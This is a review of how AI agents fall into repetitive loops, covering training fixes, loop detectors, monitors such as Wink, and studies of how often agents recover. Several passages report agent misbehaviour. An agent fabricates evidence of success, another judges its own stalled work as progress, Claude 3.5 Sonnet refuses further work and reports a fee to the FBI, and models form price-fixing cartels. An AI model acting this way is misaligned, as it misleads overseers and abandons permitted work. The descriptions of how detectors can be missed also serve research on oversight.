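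Even so, the training worked mainly by discouraging the bad action. In one training run, the average log-probability of the looping actions fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the good actions also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1. In a test at 250 looping points, the 8B agent chose the looping action in 6.0% of cases, down from 15.6%, but it was no more likely to choose the recorded good action. Instead, it submitted a final answer more often, in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

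An agent that stops early has fewer chances to loop, and one that cannot distinguish new actions from repeats can reduce its loops only by taking fewer actions. Chen and colleagues quantify this with a short proof. They assume that, given what the agent can see, every action after the first compression has a probability of at least δ of being a repeat. If the agent takes W such actions on average, the expected number of loops is at least δW. Keeping that number at or below ε therefore limits the agent to an average of at most ε/δ actions after the first compression, which is five when δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

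Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the share with loops fell from 69.1% to 29.2% with the trained agent, so shorter runs don't explain the whole improvement. But 29.2% is far above the headline figure of 6.1%, which is low in large part because it includes runs that ended after a few steps.

### Blocking and reflection

A harness can also refuse to run a repeated call. Chen and colleagues tested a blocker that instead returned the earlier result with a warning. Loops among the calls that ran fell to 5.7% of runs, but Qwen3-8B still proposed a repeated call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. It took almost as many steps as before and solved 25.3% of tasks, so the blocker saved tool calls but did not get the agent to do anything more useful.

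Asking the agent to reflect also did little. When a detector flagged it as stuck, the agent had to criticise its own behaviour before acting again. With this step, it looped in 55.3% of runs and solved 24.3% of tasks. A simple reminder left the loop rate at 58.7%. Ending the run as soon as the detector fired lowered success to 21.7%, which suggests some of the stopped agents would otherwise have solved the task.

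The blocker worked better when combined with DeLoop. The trained agent proposed repeated calls in only 13.7% of tasks, and the blocker caught most of them. Loops remained in 1.3% of runs, and the agent solved 27.7% of tasks.

### Loops as a cause or symptom of failure

Removing nearly all of Qwen3-8B's loops raised its success rate by only 0.8 points, so loops probably didn't cause most of its failures. On 164 of the 300 tasks, the trained agent answered within four steps on average. Both agents solved 30.1% of the runs on those tasks, but the trained agent took an average of 2.7 steps and the untrained agent took 13.0. The untrained agent's extra steps were mostly wasted, but they don't seem to have kept it from finding the answer. At this model size, loops look more like a result of not knowing what to do next than a cause of failure.

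Another result supports this. When agents had their full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for tasks with exact loops as for tasks without them. For repeated calls that returned something new, the ratio was 2.00. Those calls gave the agent information, so their stronger link to failure probably arises because agents make them on harder tasks. Task difficulty could also explain the link between loops and failure.

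An agent's success rate can also change independently of how often it loops. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on pairs from other environments, it still looped in 55.3% of CodeGym runs, but its success rate rose to 31.3%. *Does This Action Still Explain the Task?* (2026) reports that one method reduced both repeated actions and success in a simulated household. The paper notes that an agent that avoids loops still has to choose the right actions.

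A run that loops can still succeed. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted a repeat when an agent took the same action in the same state for at least the third time. Such repeats occurred in 44 of 134 household tasks, and 14 of those 44 runs succeeded. In a map-reading environment, 3 of 64 such runs succeeded. The developers therefore use repetition as a signal that the agent may need help.

The larger Qwen3 models provide the best evidence that loops sometimes do cause failure. With DeLoop, their success rates rose by about seven points, recovering most of what they had lost under compression. A capable agent may be able to use the steps it no longer wastes. But the training could also have taught these models something besides avoiding loops. Training Qwen3-14B on the 8B model's pairs instead of its own lowered its loop rate even further, to 9.3%, but it solved only 44.3% of tasks, slightly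 fewer than before training.

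## Unbounded retries in agent software, and automatic loop detection

Some loops are caused by the program around the model, as with the planner that retries malformed plans without limit. Hou and colleagues found that planner while searching 6,549 public agent projects for their paper *When Agents Do Not Stop*. The projects were all written in Python with one of eight common frameworks (software libraries for building agents). They confirmed 68 such cases in 47 projects.

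### Loops that the harness permits

Hou and colleagues' tool reads a project's source code without running it:

1. It records the program's loops, model calls, tool calls, changes to stored data, and limits such as a maximum number of turns. It also models the frameworks themselves, because two pieces of code may form a loop only through a framework setting.
2. It joins these records into a graph and finds every path by which execution can return to an earlier point.
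3. It keeps the paths that make costly calls or enlarge the context on each pass, and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole path.

A loop that ends only when the model stops requesting tool calls can run indefinitely, because the model may never stop. A step limit also has to cover any outer loop that restarts the agent. Otherwise, an agent limited to 25 steps gets another 25 with each restart.

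The code analysis produced 340 candidates. A language model filtered out the likely false alarms, which left 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 of these by reading the code. The count therefore covers programs that could loop without limit, whether or not they ever did. The true number is probably higher, since alerts from two other methods led the researchers to seven cases that their tool had missed.

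The 68 cases affected 47 projects. Of these cases, 17 were retries, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were agent conversations with no turn limit.

One of the tool-call cases is in NVIDIA's *ai-virtual-assistant*, which sends the conversation to the model inside a "while True" loop. If the model returns a tool call or some text, the function passes it on and the loop ends. If the response is empty, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again, without counting the attempts.

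Retrying works well when empty responses are occasional. But if something in the conversation makes the model return nothing every time, the program keeps making paid calls, each slightly longer than the last. A limit of five attempts would fix this and would rarely end a run that could have recovered. If one response in ten is empty and the attempts are independent, all five fail only once in 100,000 times.

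The planner's loop is worse in one respect, because it sends the same request every time. With greedy decoding, it would keep getting the same malformed plan back, so the loop would be absorbing.

### What a step limit can do

Most frameworks offer limits. LangGraph, for example, stops after 25 steps by default, according to *The cognitive companion* (2026). Yet 23 of the 68 cases were in LangGraph projects. Hou and colleagues note that developers may leave limits out, set them badly or put them outside the path that repeats.

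A step limit fixes a loop like NVIDIA's because the missing limit caused it. When the model itself keeps choosing the same call, a limit stops the run with the task unfinished but makes the agent no more likely to escape the loop. With a limit of 50 steps, an agent that enters a loop at step 10 still wastes 40 steps. A lower limit would reduce that waste but would also cut off long runs that are going well.

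Reading the code cannot reveal these loops in advance, so the harness has to look for them during the run. The 2026 paper *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* gives a typical reason for adding a detector. The developers' agents kept trying to read a file that did not exist, and their iteration limits were too coarse to catch the repetition. Their harness now computes a short fingerprint of each call from the tool's name and arguments, and looks for repeats among the last 20 calls.

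### Counting repeated calls

OpenHands' *agent stuck detector*, which is on by default, looks for five patterns in the record since the user's last message:

- the same action with the same observation, at least four times
- the same action ending in an error, at least three times
- at least three messages in a row from the agent, without user input or meaningful progress
- two different pairs of action and observation that alternate for at least six cycles
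- repeated errors because the context is too long

The detector ignores event IDs and usage figures but compares the agent's written reasoning as well as its calls. It may therefore miss an agent that gives a new reason each time it runs the same command.

Other detectors count repeats differently. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) sends a reminder after five identical calls in a row, and any different call resets the count. OpenRouter's *doom loop detection* keeps a separate count for each tool, so calls to other tools do not reset it. It could count all three repeated server searches in Chen and colleagues' example if the agent had not searched from another square in between. If a model makes five identical calls at once, OpenRouter counts them as one, because the model has not yet received a result. Developers can specify which arguments to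 compare for each tool, so that a new timestamp in every call does not hide a loop.

### Checking for progress

Another approach is to measure progress on the task directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests tracking the number of passing tests, for example, and treating the agent as stuck if that number does not improve within a set number of steps. This can catch loops in which every call is different. But it would also flag an agent that needs to read code for longer than that before it can make more tests pass.

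The measure also has to come from outside the agent. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent system that worked on a consumer website for about six weeks and judged its own results. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The system rewarded new analysis, so an analysis of its own lack of progress could count as progress. After the operators switched to an outside check based on real results, the system moved from writing analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is one uncontrolled case, but it shows how a progress check can fail when the agent supplies the evidence.

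### Two opposite entropy signals

Some detectors use entropy to track how varied an agent's recent actions are. If pᵢ is the share of an agent's recent calls that used tool i, the entropy of its tool use, in bits, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Four tools used equally often give exactly 2 bits. Ten calls do not divide evenly among four tools, so the closest possible split gives slightly less:

| Last ten calls | Entropy |
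|---|---|
| One tool, ten times | 0 bits |
| Two tools, five times each | 1 bit |
| Four tools, used 3, 3, 2 and 2 times | 1.97 bits |

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) treat a rise in this entropy as a warning. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks and looked for "meltdown", a change from coherent work to behaviour such as looping or inventing tool results. Their Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which the entropy of the last five calls is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five calls earlier.

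In a window of five calls, the entropy exceeds the threshold of 1.711 bits only if the agent has used at least four different tools. An agent that repeats one call or alternates between two can never exceed it, but one that lists a directory, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests can do so during sensible work.

On the longest tasks, DeepSeek V3 triggered the signal in 19% of runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, compared with at most 4% for the other models. These two models also had the highest average scores on these tasks. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models try ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral, for example when an agent calls the same tool repeatedly with slightly different arguments. But repeated calls to one tool lower this entropy. A simpler explanation is that capable agents use a wider range of tools in ordinary work.

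The signal's accuracy is unknown because Khanal and colleagues left the comparison with hand-labelled meltdowns to future work. Their harness also stopped any run that made the same call three times within six steps, so many exact loops would have ended early anyway.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, look for a fall in entropy. They calculate entropy from the probabilities of the tokens in each action rather than from the names of the tools, so it is low when the model is nearly certain what to write, whichever tool it uses. In runs that ended in loops, entropy drifted from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began. Their detector compares recent values with values from normal behaviour using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of numbers tends to be lower than another.

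*TIDE* (2026) also found very low action entropy during loops and attributes most loops to overconfidence. But low entropy within a loop is weak evidence of what caused it, because repeated text becomes more probable with each copy. The early decline that Duan and colleagues found is more useful because it starts before exact repetition.

Duan and colleagues tested two responses, raising the temperature and summarising the context. For Klear-8B-SFT, the share of runs with loops fell from 26.7% to 22.9% with a higher temperature and to 24.5% with summaries. For Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, it fell from 13.7% to 8.2% and 9.6% respectively. Even the largest reduction left more than half of the looping runs. Summaries reduced looping in this study, but routine compression increased it in *DeLoop*, perhaps because a summary written when an agent is about to loop removes repetitive material. Summaries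 also preserved the accuracy of strong models better than a higher temperature did.

A detector that flags increasingly varied tool use will miss an agent stuck on one call. One that flags increasingly predictable actions may miss an agent that keeps switching tools without making progress, and may also flag an agent whose actions are predictable because the right next step is clear. Measuring predictability from tool names would make such false alarms more likely, since an agent that reads ten different files with one tool has a tool-name entropy of 0 bits. Token probabilities avoid that problem, but not every commercial model service provides them.

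### Correcting agents in use

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model at Meta to detect misbehaviour in coding agents that served thousands of developers. Every few steps, while the agent keeps working, the model checks the record of the run for problems such as loops, failing tool calls and departures from the user's instructions. If it finds one, the harness adds a short correction to the agent's context.

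Similar classifiers found loops in 5.2% of about 43,000 runs, and some kind of misbehaviour in 29%. Claude Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often, in 3.6% of runs compared with 2.2%.

The researchers then examined 10,554 runs in which Wink had intervened. They counted an agent as recovered if a judging model saw that the misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was making progress over the next 15 steps:

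| Problem | Recovered, runs with one correction | Recovered, runs with several corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems, chiefly loops | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Failing tool calls | 91.6% | 87.9% |
| Departures from instructions | 87.8% | 78.5% |
| All | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The 90.9% partly results from how the researchers grouped the runs. An agent that keeps looping after its first correction is likely to receive another, which moves its run into the other group. Across all the runs, 84.9% recovered. Recovery does not mean that the agent completed its task, and some agents would have recovered without help. Nanda and colleagues saw cases where the correction arrived after the agent had changed course.

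The comparisons with uncorrected agents are better evidence of Wink's effect, and they show that it helped, but much less than the recovery rates might suggest. In one test, the detector found misbehaviour in 15.1% of its checks when the harness sent corrections and 18.6% when it did not. In a separate 15-day trial, corrections reduced token use per session by 5.3% and the number of times engineers had to step in by 4.2%.

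The researchers also labelled a sample of runs that did not recover. In 37% of them, the agent ignored the correction, and in 22% it ended the task too early. Faults in the editor or tools accounted for 19%, and difficult merge conflicts (incompatible changes to the same code) for 11%. In the remaining 11%, the agent had misjudged its own state. Clearer corrections might help the agents that ignored them, but would not fix faults in the editor or tools.

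A much simpler reminder can also end a loop. *RADAgent* (2026), a system for processing DNA sequencing data, uses an open model that tends to repeat a tool call when it should stop. A reminder to write a summary ended the loop in 12 of 14 cases, and the other two ran until they reached the limit on calls. Refusing to run a repeated call does less to change the agent's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that their agent kept proposing calls that the harness had blocked.

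### False alarms and missed loops

How sensitive a detector should be depends on what the harness does after an alarm. An unnecessary reminder uses a few tokens, but stopping a run by mistake can lose a correct solution. *BAGEN* (2026) measured this trade-off by prompting models at each turn to judge whether they could still complete the task, and ending the run if the answer was no. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a predictor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of all tokens when set to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. Both methods predict failure in general, so their results are only a rough guide to the trade-off in stopping loops.

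A harness can reduce the damage from false alarms by responding more strongly as the evidence grows. At their default thresholds, the detectors in OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* warn after 10 repeats and block the call after 20 if the results are also identical. They are off unless the user enables them, because the developers think flagship models rarely need them. A stricter check is on by default, but it runs only just after the harness has compressed an overfull context, and it ends the run if the next three calls and their results are all identical.

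Repetition in correct output can also trigger a loop detector. *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes an answer that broke off in the middle of a long internet address written in binary. The detector had mistaken a long run of zeros in the address for a text loop.

Polling is harder to handle. Suppose an agent starts a four-hour job and checks it every 15 minutes. After an hour, the reply has been "still running" four times, which is enough for OpenHands to flag the agent as stuck if its written reasoning has also stayed the same. A threshold of 20 would let this agent finish, but an agent that checks every ten seconds would reach that threshold in under four minutes.

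Some tools can be called repeatedly without harm, so OpenRouter lets developers exempt them from loop detection, and OpenClaw has a separate detector for known polling tools. OpenClaw also ignores details such as process IDs and running times when it compares the results of shell commands, because these can change when nothing else does. This helps it catch real loops but also makes more legitimate polls look identical.

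If loop detection exempted all polling, it would let some real loops continue. *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING"*, a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes one. A coding agent started a command in the background and kept checking whether it had finished. The user could see that it had, but the status tool always reported that it was still running, and the user had to stop the agent by hand. To distinguish this from waiting for a slow job, the harness needs information beyond the agent's record, such as a direct check of the process or an estimate of how long the job should take.

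The harness can avoid much of this difficulty by doing the waiting itself. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark of monitoring tasks, provides a tool that accepts a condition and a maximum waiting time from the agent. The tool watches a web page, queries a model about new changes, and makes a final check when the time runs out. The agent makes one call with a firm time limit, so a long series of identical calls becomes better evidence of a loop.

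Repeated status checks can use many tokens. *The Agent Board* (2026) simulated an agent that checked a job every 15 minutes and kept its full history in the context. The agent used an average of 273 tokens for a 10-minute job and 152,025 for a 24-hour job, because every check sent the growing history to the model again. An agent that saw only the current status used 11,881 tokens for the 24-hour job.

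## How common loops are and how often agents recover

Detectors and reminders are most useful if agents rarely recover on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent accepts a wrong intermediate result, fails to detect or undo it, and carries it through the rest of the run. Such an agent may be in a loop, but it may also be doing new work based on a false assumption. Most of the evidence on recovery covers this wider class of persistent failures, so it doesn't show how often agents escape exact loops. Chen and colleagues' training method depends on agents that escaped exact loops, so at least some of these loops do end.

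### Loops in a simulated business

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and sending a second agent to fill the machine. Nine models each made five runs of up to 2,000 messages, seeing only the last 30,000 tokens of their history. Every model had runs that went off course, and Backlund and Petersson reported that agents rarely recovered from what they call "meltdown" loops.

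The trouble usually started with a small mistake. An email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem, but the agents reacted in other ways:

- An agent running on o3-mini began to write that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that does so. It failed to call any tool for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended.
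- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. It then refused to continue for the rest of the run, nearly 700 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day to demand a refund, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up by message 245. Over 700 messages later it began telling a story about itself, in which it checked its inbox. Around message 1,081 it noticed that the delivery email was newer than its failed attempt to restock. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

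Of these agents, only the one running o3-mini sent nearly identical messages. Haiku wrote a new email each time, so a detector for repeated calls would have missed it.

Gemini 2.0 Flash needed more than 800 messages to recover. With a limit of 1,000 messages, its run would have appeared unrecoverable. The o3-mini run might or might not have recovered with more time. Backlund and Petersson say that derailed runs "rarely" recover but do not report how many did, so we cannot calculate an escape rate.

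### Recovery after a first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, measured recovery on a much larger scale. They collected 2,518 runs from three benchmarks. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks they classify as computer use. Another 565 came from SWE-bench, where agents fix bugs in real software projects, and 102 came from a benchmark of biological data analysis.

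Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. An agent recovered if it solved the task anyway.

Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a first mistake. In 38.5%, a model that read the agent's later reasoning found no sign that the agent had noticed it. These rates exclude 588 failed runs, about 43% of all failures, in which the annotators could not find a single decisive mistake.

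After a first mistake, agents solved the task in 72% of software runs but only 19% of terminal runs. The average recovery rate of 30.5% mostly reflects terminal tasks, because nearly three-quarters of the runs came from Terminal-Bench. If the two benchmarks counted equally, the rate would be about 45%.

Within each benchmark, agents recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed their mistake, with the two rates differing by at most two percentage points. In the software runs, agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases and usually solved the task anyway. In the terminal runs, they usually noticed their mistakes but rarely recovered.

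Rahman and colleagues attribute the contrast to feedback. In a software project, a failing test reveals an error the agent missed, and a passing test confirms the fix. This is plausible, but the terminal tasks may also have been harder for these agents. The researchers call their recovery findings directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

Only some of these persistent failures were loops. Rahman and colleagues used two language models to sort 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs into types. Faulty actions made up 45.1% of the mistakes, and the most common were invalid commands and failed actions that the agent ran again without meaningful change. The two models often disagreed about the exact type of a mistake, so the broader categories are more reliable than a precise share for repeated actions would be. Termination mistakes, which include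 failing to stop while going in circles, made up 2.7% of the total, and memory mistakes, which include redoing finished work, made up 1.2%.

The judges traced about two-thirds of the faulty actions to an earlier mistake. Repeating an action was therefore more often the result of a failure than its cause. Agents "kept going" after a first mistake in 72.6% of runs. That figure includes agents that made new mistakes, declared the task finished or never checked their work, so it does not measure how often agents looped.

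### How long errors last

To measure how errors cluster, Rahman and colleagues calculated a stickiness ratio:

P(step is wrong | previous step was wrong) / P(step is wrong | previous step was correct).

| | Software tasks | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Stickiness ratio | 13.7 | 10.9 |

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong step. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because a hard task can also produce several errors in a row.

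The ratios are high mainly because errors after a correct step are rare. In the software runs, a wrong step was followed by a correct one about 60% of the time, so the average streak of errors was about 1.7 steps long. In the terminal tasks, the average was about 2.4 steps. Some streaks must have been much longer, but the typical one was far from absorbing.

An agent can return to correct steps without having recovered, however. The annotators judged each step by what the agent knew at the time, so many steps could be labelled correct after an earlier mistake had ruined the result. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct. A mistake's effects can therefore last much longer than the streak of wrong steps, and a model that tracks only whether each step is correct will not capture them.

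### When a failed run is past saving

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, asked when failed runs become unrecoverable. They studied 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, 1,184 of them failures, from seven models in three harnesses. Their models and tasks overlap with those of Rahman and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent. A language model drafted the labels, and human annotators checked them and marked three points in each failed run:

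- The decisive error is the one that determined the failure. The median was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the agent never recovered. Half of the failed runs had reached it by about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first evidence in the record that something is wrong. The median was about step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents often worked for a long time after lock-in. In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a project's directory with a command that failed without an error message, then built a whole website in the wrong directory. The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, but the first visible sign of the problem came at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the agent was not in a repository.

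In that example, the agent could have checked its directory at step 7 or moved the finished files at step 23. Lock-in describes what the agent did, so it doesn't show that recovery was impossible. Zhao and colleagues say explicitly that they call an error unrecoverable only in the sense that they never saw the agent recover from it.

By this definition, a failed run can have a lock-in point even if the agent had a fair chance of escaping at every later step. Suppose each agent in a group has a 5% chance per step of correcting an error, with 15 steps left. About 46% of them would still be stuck when their runs ended, and the annotators would mark all of those errors as unrecoverable. The step numbers therefore can't show that the agents were in absorbing states, but they do show that decisive errors tend to happen early in a run and that visible signs of failure tend to appear late.

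Zhao and colleagues also recorded what agents mostly did after lock-in. "Wasted steps" in the table are all the steps the failed runs took after lock-in.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
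| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repeating the same approach is the closest of these behaviours to a loop. It was the main behaviour in only 15% of failed runs but accounted for 29% of the wasted steps. This category is broader than exact repetition, because an agent can pursue one failed strategy through many different commands. Repairing the wrong problem was more common and wasted more steps, but an agent may try something new each time it does this.

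In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. This rate is not directly comparable with the 30.5% reported by Rahman and colleagues, because it covers only successful runs. If agents recovered from an error in about 433 successful runs and did not recover in 1,184 failed runs, they recovered in about 27% of the runs with an error. This comparison is rough, because the studies define errors differently and agents may also have corrected some errors in failed runs.

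Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, while failed attempts went on for 12. Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but 92% of the successful agents responded to at least one signal before lock-in, compared with 37% of the failed ones. This suggests that the failed agents often had useful information and did not act on it.

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, found a similar pattern in run length. They compared three software agents on two versions of SWE-bench, counting each thought, action and result as a separate step. Failed runs were longer on average in every comparison, by 12.6% to 82.5%. The largest difference was for OpenHands on the Verified version, where successful runs averaged 54 steps and failed runs averaged 99. Failed runs also varied more in length, which suggests that some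 agents failed quickly while others continued much longer.

A long run is only weak evidence of a loop, since hard problems also take longer. Long runs can still succeed. On the Lite version, SWE-agent's longest successful run had 537 steps, and its longest failed run had 351.

### Recovery by type of failure

In robotics, a failed action often leaves a visible result, such as an object still lying on the table, which makes it easier to tell when an agent has recovered. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as it controlled robots on 12 benchmarks. The agent stated the purpose of each action, and the same model, acting as a critic, judged whether the action had achieved it. Using one model for both roles could bias the results, but the critic mistook only 19 of 264 failed actions for successes on a human-labelled test set.

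Du and colleagues followed 12,163 failed actions. They counted a failure as recovered if a later action repaired it or worked around it, even if the agent later failed the task. By this measure, the agent recovered from 38.9% of failures within 10 actions and from 57.7% by the end of the attempt. For the first failure in each attempt, the recovery rate by the end was 76.2%. These rates are not comparable with those of Rahman and colleagues, who required the agent to solve the whole task.

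Recovery depended on the kind of failure:

| Failure | What went wrong | Recovered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete motion | The robot stopped before finishing a movement | 68.2% |
| Grasp | The robot failed to pick up or hold an object | 63.7% |
| Interference | The robot hit or moved something by accident | 59.1% |
| Alignment | An object or tool missed its target | 35.7% |
| Effect | A tool made contact but did not do its job | 29.6% |

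For alignment and effect failures, the recovery rate rose by less than three percentage points after the first 30 actions. The agent's chance of escape may fall sharply with time, or the remaining cases may have been too hard from the start. Some attempts had also ended by then, so the agent could no longer recover.

The results for individual benchmarks show how much the length of an attempt can matter. The average lengths in the table come from dividing each benchmark's annotated actions by its number of attempts:

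| Benchmark | Average actions per attempt | Recovered within 10 actions | Recovered by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-MAX | 100 | 18% | 100% |
| RoboDojo | 50 | 41% | 57% |
| OpenViTac | 18 | 40% | 66% |
| UniVTAC | 16 | 15% | 17% |
| StationeryBench | 15 | 31% | 32% |

On LIBERO-MAX, the agent recovered from fewer than one failure in five within 10 actions but eventually recovered from all of them. A test that stopped after 10 actions would have made most of these failures look permanent. On StationeryBench, the recovery rate barely rose after 10 actions, but the attempts were much shorter than on LIBERO-MAX.

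The length of attempts does not explain all the differences in recovery. Attempts on OpenViTac were also short, but the agent still recovered from 66% of failures. Alignment problems caused 86% of those failures, so the agent must have recovered from at least 60% of the alignment failures, far above the average for that type. Whether an agent can recover therefore depends on the particular task as well as the type of failure and the number of actions left.

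Some failures persisted without being exact loops. In 9.5% of grasp failures, the agent went on with the motions of lifting or carrying an object after the gripper had lost it.

### Older and newer models

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR read 31 failed runs by an agent using a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using the newer o1, and assigned each run one main cause. Repeating failed actions was the main cause of over a third of the GPT-4 failures but only 2 of the o1 failures.

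A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show how often either agent looped across all its runs. METR notes that o1 may have failed on harder tasks. The o1 agent gave up too early in half of its failures, compared with a quarter for GPT-4. Giving up early leaves an agent less time to repeat itself, which may explain some of the decline in repetition.

Vending-Bench 2, the successor to Vending-Bench, offers indirect evidence about newer models. According to Epoch AI, agents run the vending business for a simulated year, dealing with unreliable suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the average final balance across five runs. Andon Labs, which created the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than any model has earned.

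*AutoVend* (2026) describes a variant in which several agents compete, each running one machine. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished a test of this kind with the highest average balance, $11,182. In the original benchmark, only one run by the two best models, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with more than its starting $500 in cash. The rules differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, an agent that stopped working early in most of its runs would be unlikely to average over $11,000, so the result suggests that long breakdowns have become less common. An average of a few runs could still include one that got stuck, and the balance does not show whether the agent also had shorter loops.

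Newer models do not always perform better. Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that collects news about the company, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs, so poor results can have causes other than loops.

Exact repetition also seems less prominent in recent studies of computer use. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) examined how models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed on long tasks and identified five main problems:

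- They missed or lost track of information.
- They acted on a screen that had already changed.
- They lacked knowledge of the software or the workflow.
- They did not check their work well enough.
- They gradually lost track of the task's requirements and their own earlier decisions.

Repetition is not one of the five, although an agent that loses track of its progress may well repeat a step.

Claude Opus 4.5 still looped in some of Nanda and colleagues' runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in many of Chen and colleagues' runs. However, Gemini solved the task in slightly more than half of its looping runs under compression.

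## What loops change in the arithmetic of independent errors

The independent-error formula, (1 − e)^n, does not distinguish errors scattered through a run from errors in one long loop. A model with two states, working and stuck, can represent the difference, with runs entering the stuck state at rate a and escaping it at rate r. Every step in the stuck state counts as wrong. To keep the arithmetic simple, all runs start in the working state and have the same length.

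### One error rate, very different runs

Suppose 10% of all steps are wrong across runs of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the probability that a run contains no errors is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

Now suppose that every error comes from a permanent loop, so r is zero. An agent is still working after t steps with probability (1 − a)^t, and the average share of wrong steps is

1 − (1/100) Σ (1 − a)^t, with t running from 1 to 100.

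This comes to about 10% when a is 0.21%. The chance of a run with no errors is then 0.9979^100, or about 81%. All the errors fall in the other 19% of runs, where about half the steps are in the loop.

Most real loops lie between these extremes. In each row of the table, the entry rate is set so that 10% of steps are wrong:

| Escape rate | Average stay in a loop | Entry rate | Flawless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
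| 90% (independent errors) | 1.1 steps | 10% | 0.003% |
| 50% | 2 steps | 5.6% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10 steps | 1.2% | 29% |
| 2% | 50 steps | 0.38% | 68% |
| 0% | Unlimited | 0.21% | 81% |

Even short streaks of errors make flawless runs much more common than independent errors at the same average rate would. Rahman and colleagues measured error rates after correct and wrong steps in terminal tasks. Those rates imply that about 11% of steps are wrong and 6.6% of 50-step runs are flawless. If the errors were independent, only 0.3% of runs would be flawless. The comparison is rough because the measured rates pool easy and hard tasks.

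At a fixed average error rate, persistent confusion leaves more runs flawless than independent errors do. Khanal and colleagues, however, expect reliability to fall faster than independent errors would imply, partly because a confused agent tends to stay confused. They also expect persistent confusion to make results more variable, which is true of the number of wrong steps. In the 100-step example, the standard deviation is 3 steps with independent errors and about 24 with a permanent loop.

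### Exponential decline without independent errors

If loops are permanent and a run succeeds only when it never enters one, the chance of success is (1 − a)^n. With an entry rate of 0.5% per step, success falls from 61% at 100 steps to 37% at 200 and 13% at 400. Independent errors at the same rate give the same curve, because their formula is the same with e in place of a. In a permanent loop, however, the first error guarantees all the rest, so an exponential decline in success does not show that errors are independent.

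If errors are independent and occur at 0.5% of steps, a 200-step run contains one wrong step on average. If the first error instead starts a permanent loop, every later step is also wrong, and the average rises to 74.

The curves match because the chance of a flawless run depends only on the chance of a first error. Wang and colleagues write this in a general form. If λₜ is the hazard, the chance of failing at step t given no failure before it, the chance of surviving N steps is

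(1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_N).

This product does not describe what happens after a failure. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* uses the same reasoning to prove an upper bound. If a model whose claims have all been correct so far always has at least probability α of getting the next one wrong, then the probability that all M claims are correct is at most (1 − α)^M. The proof multiplies conditional probabilities, so it does not require errors to be independent. The bound does not limit the probability that the final answer is correct, since the model may correct an earlier claim.

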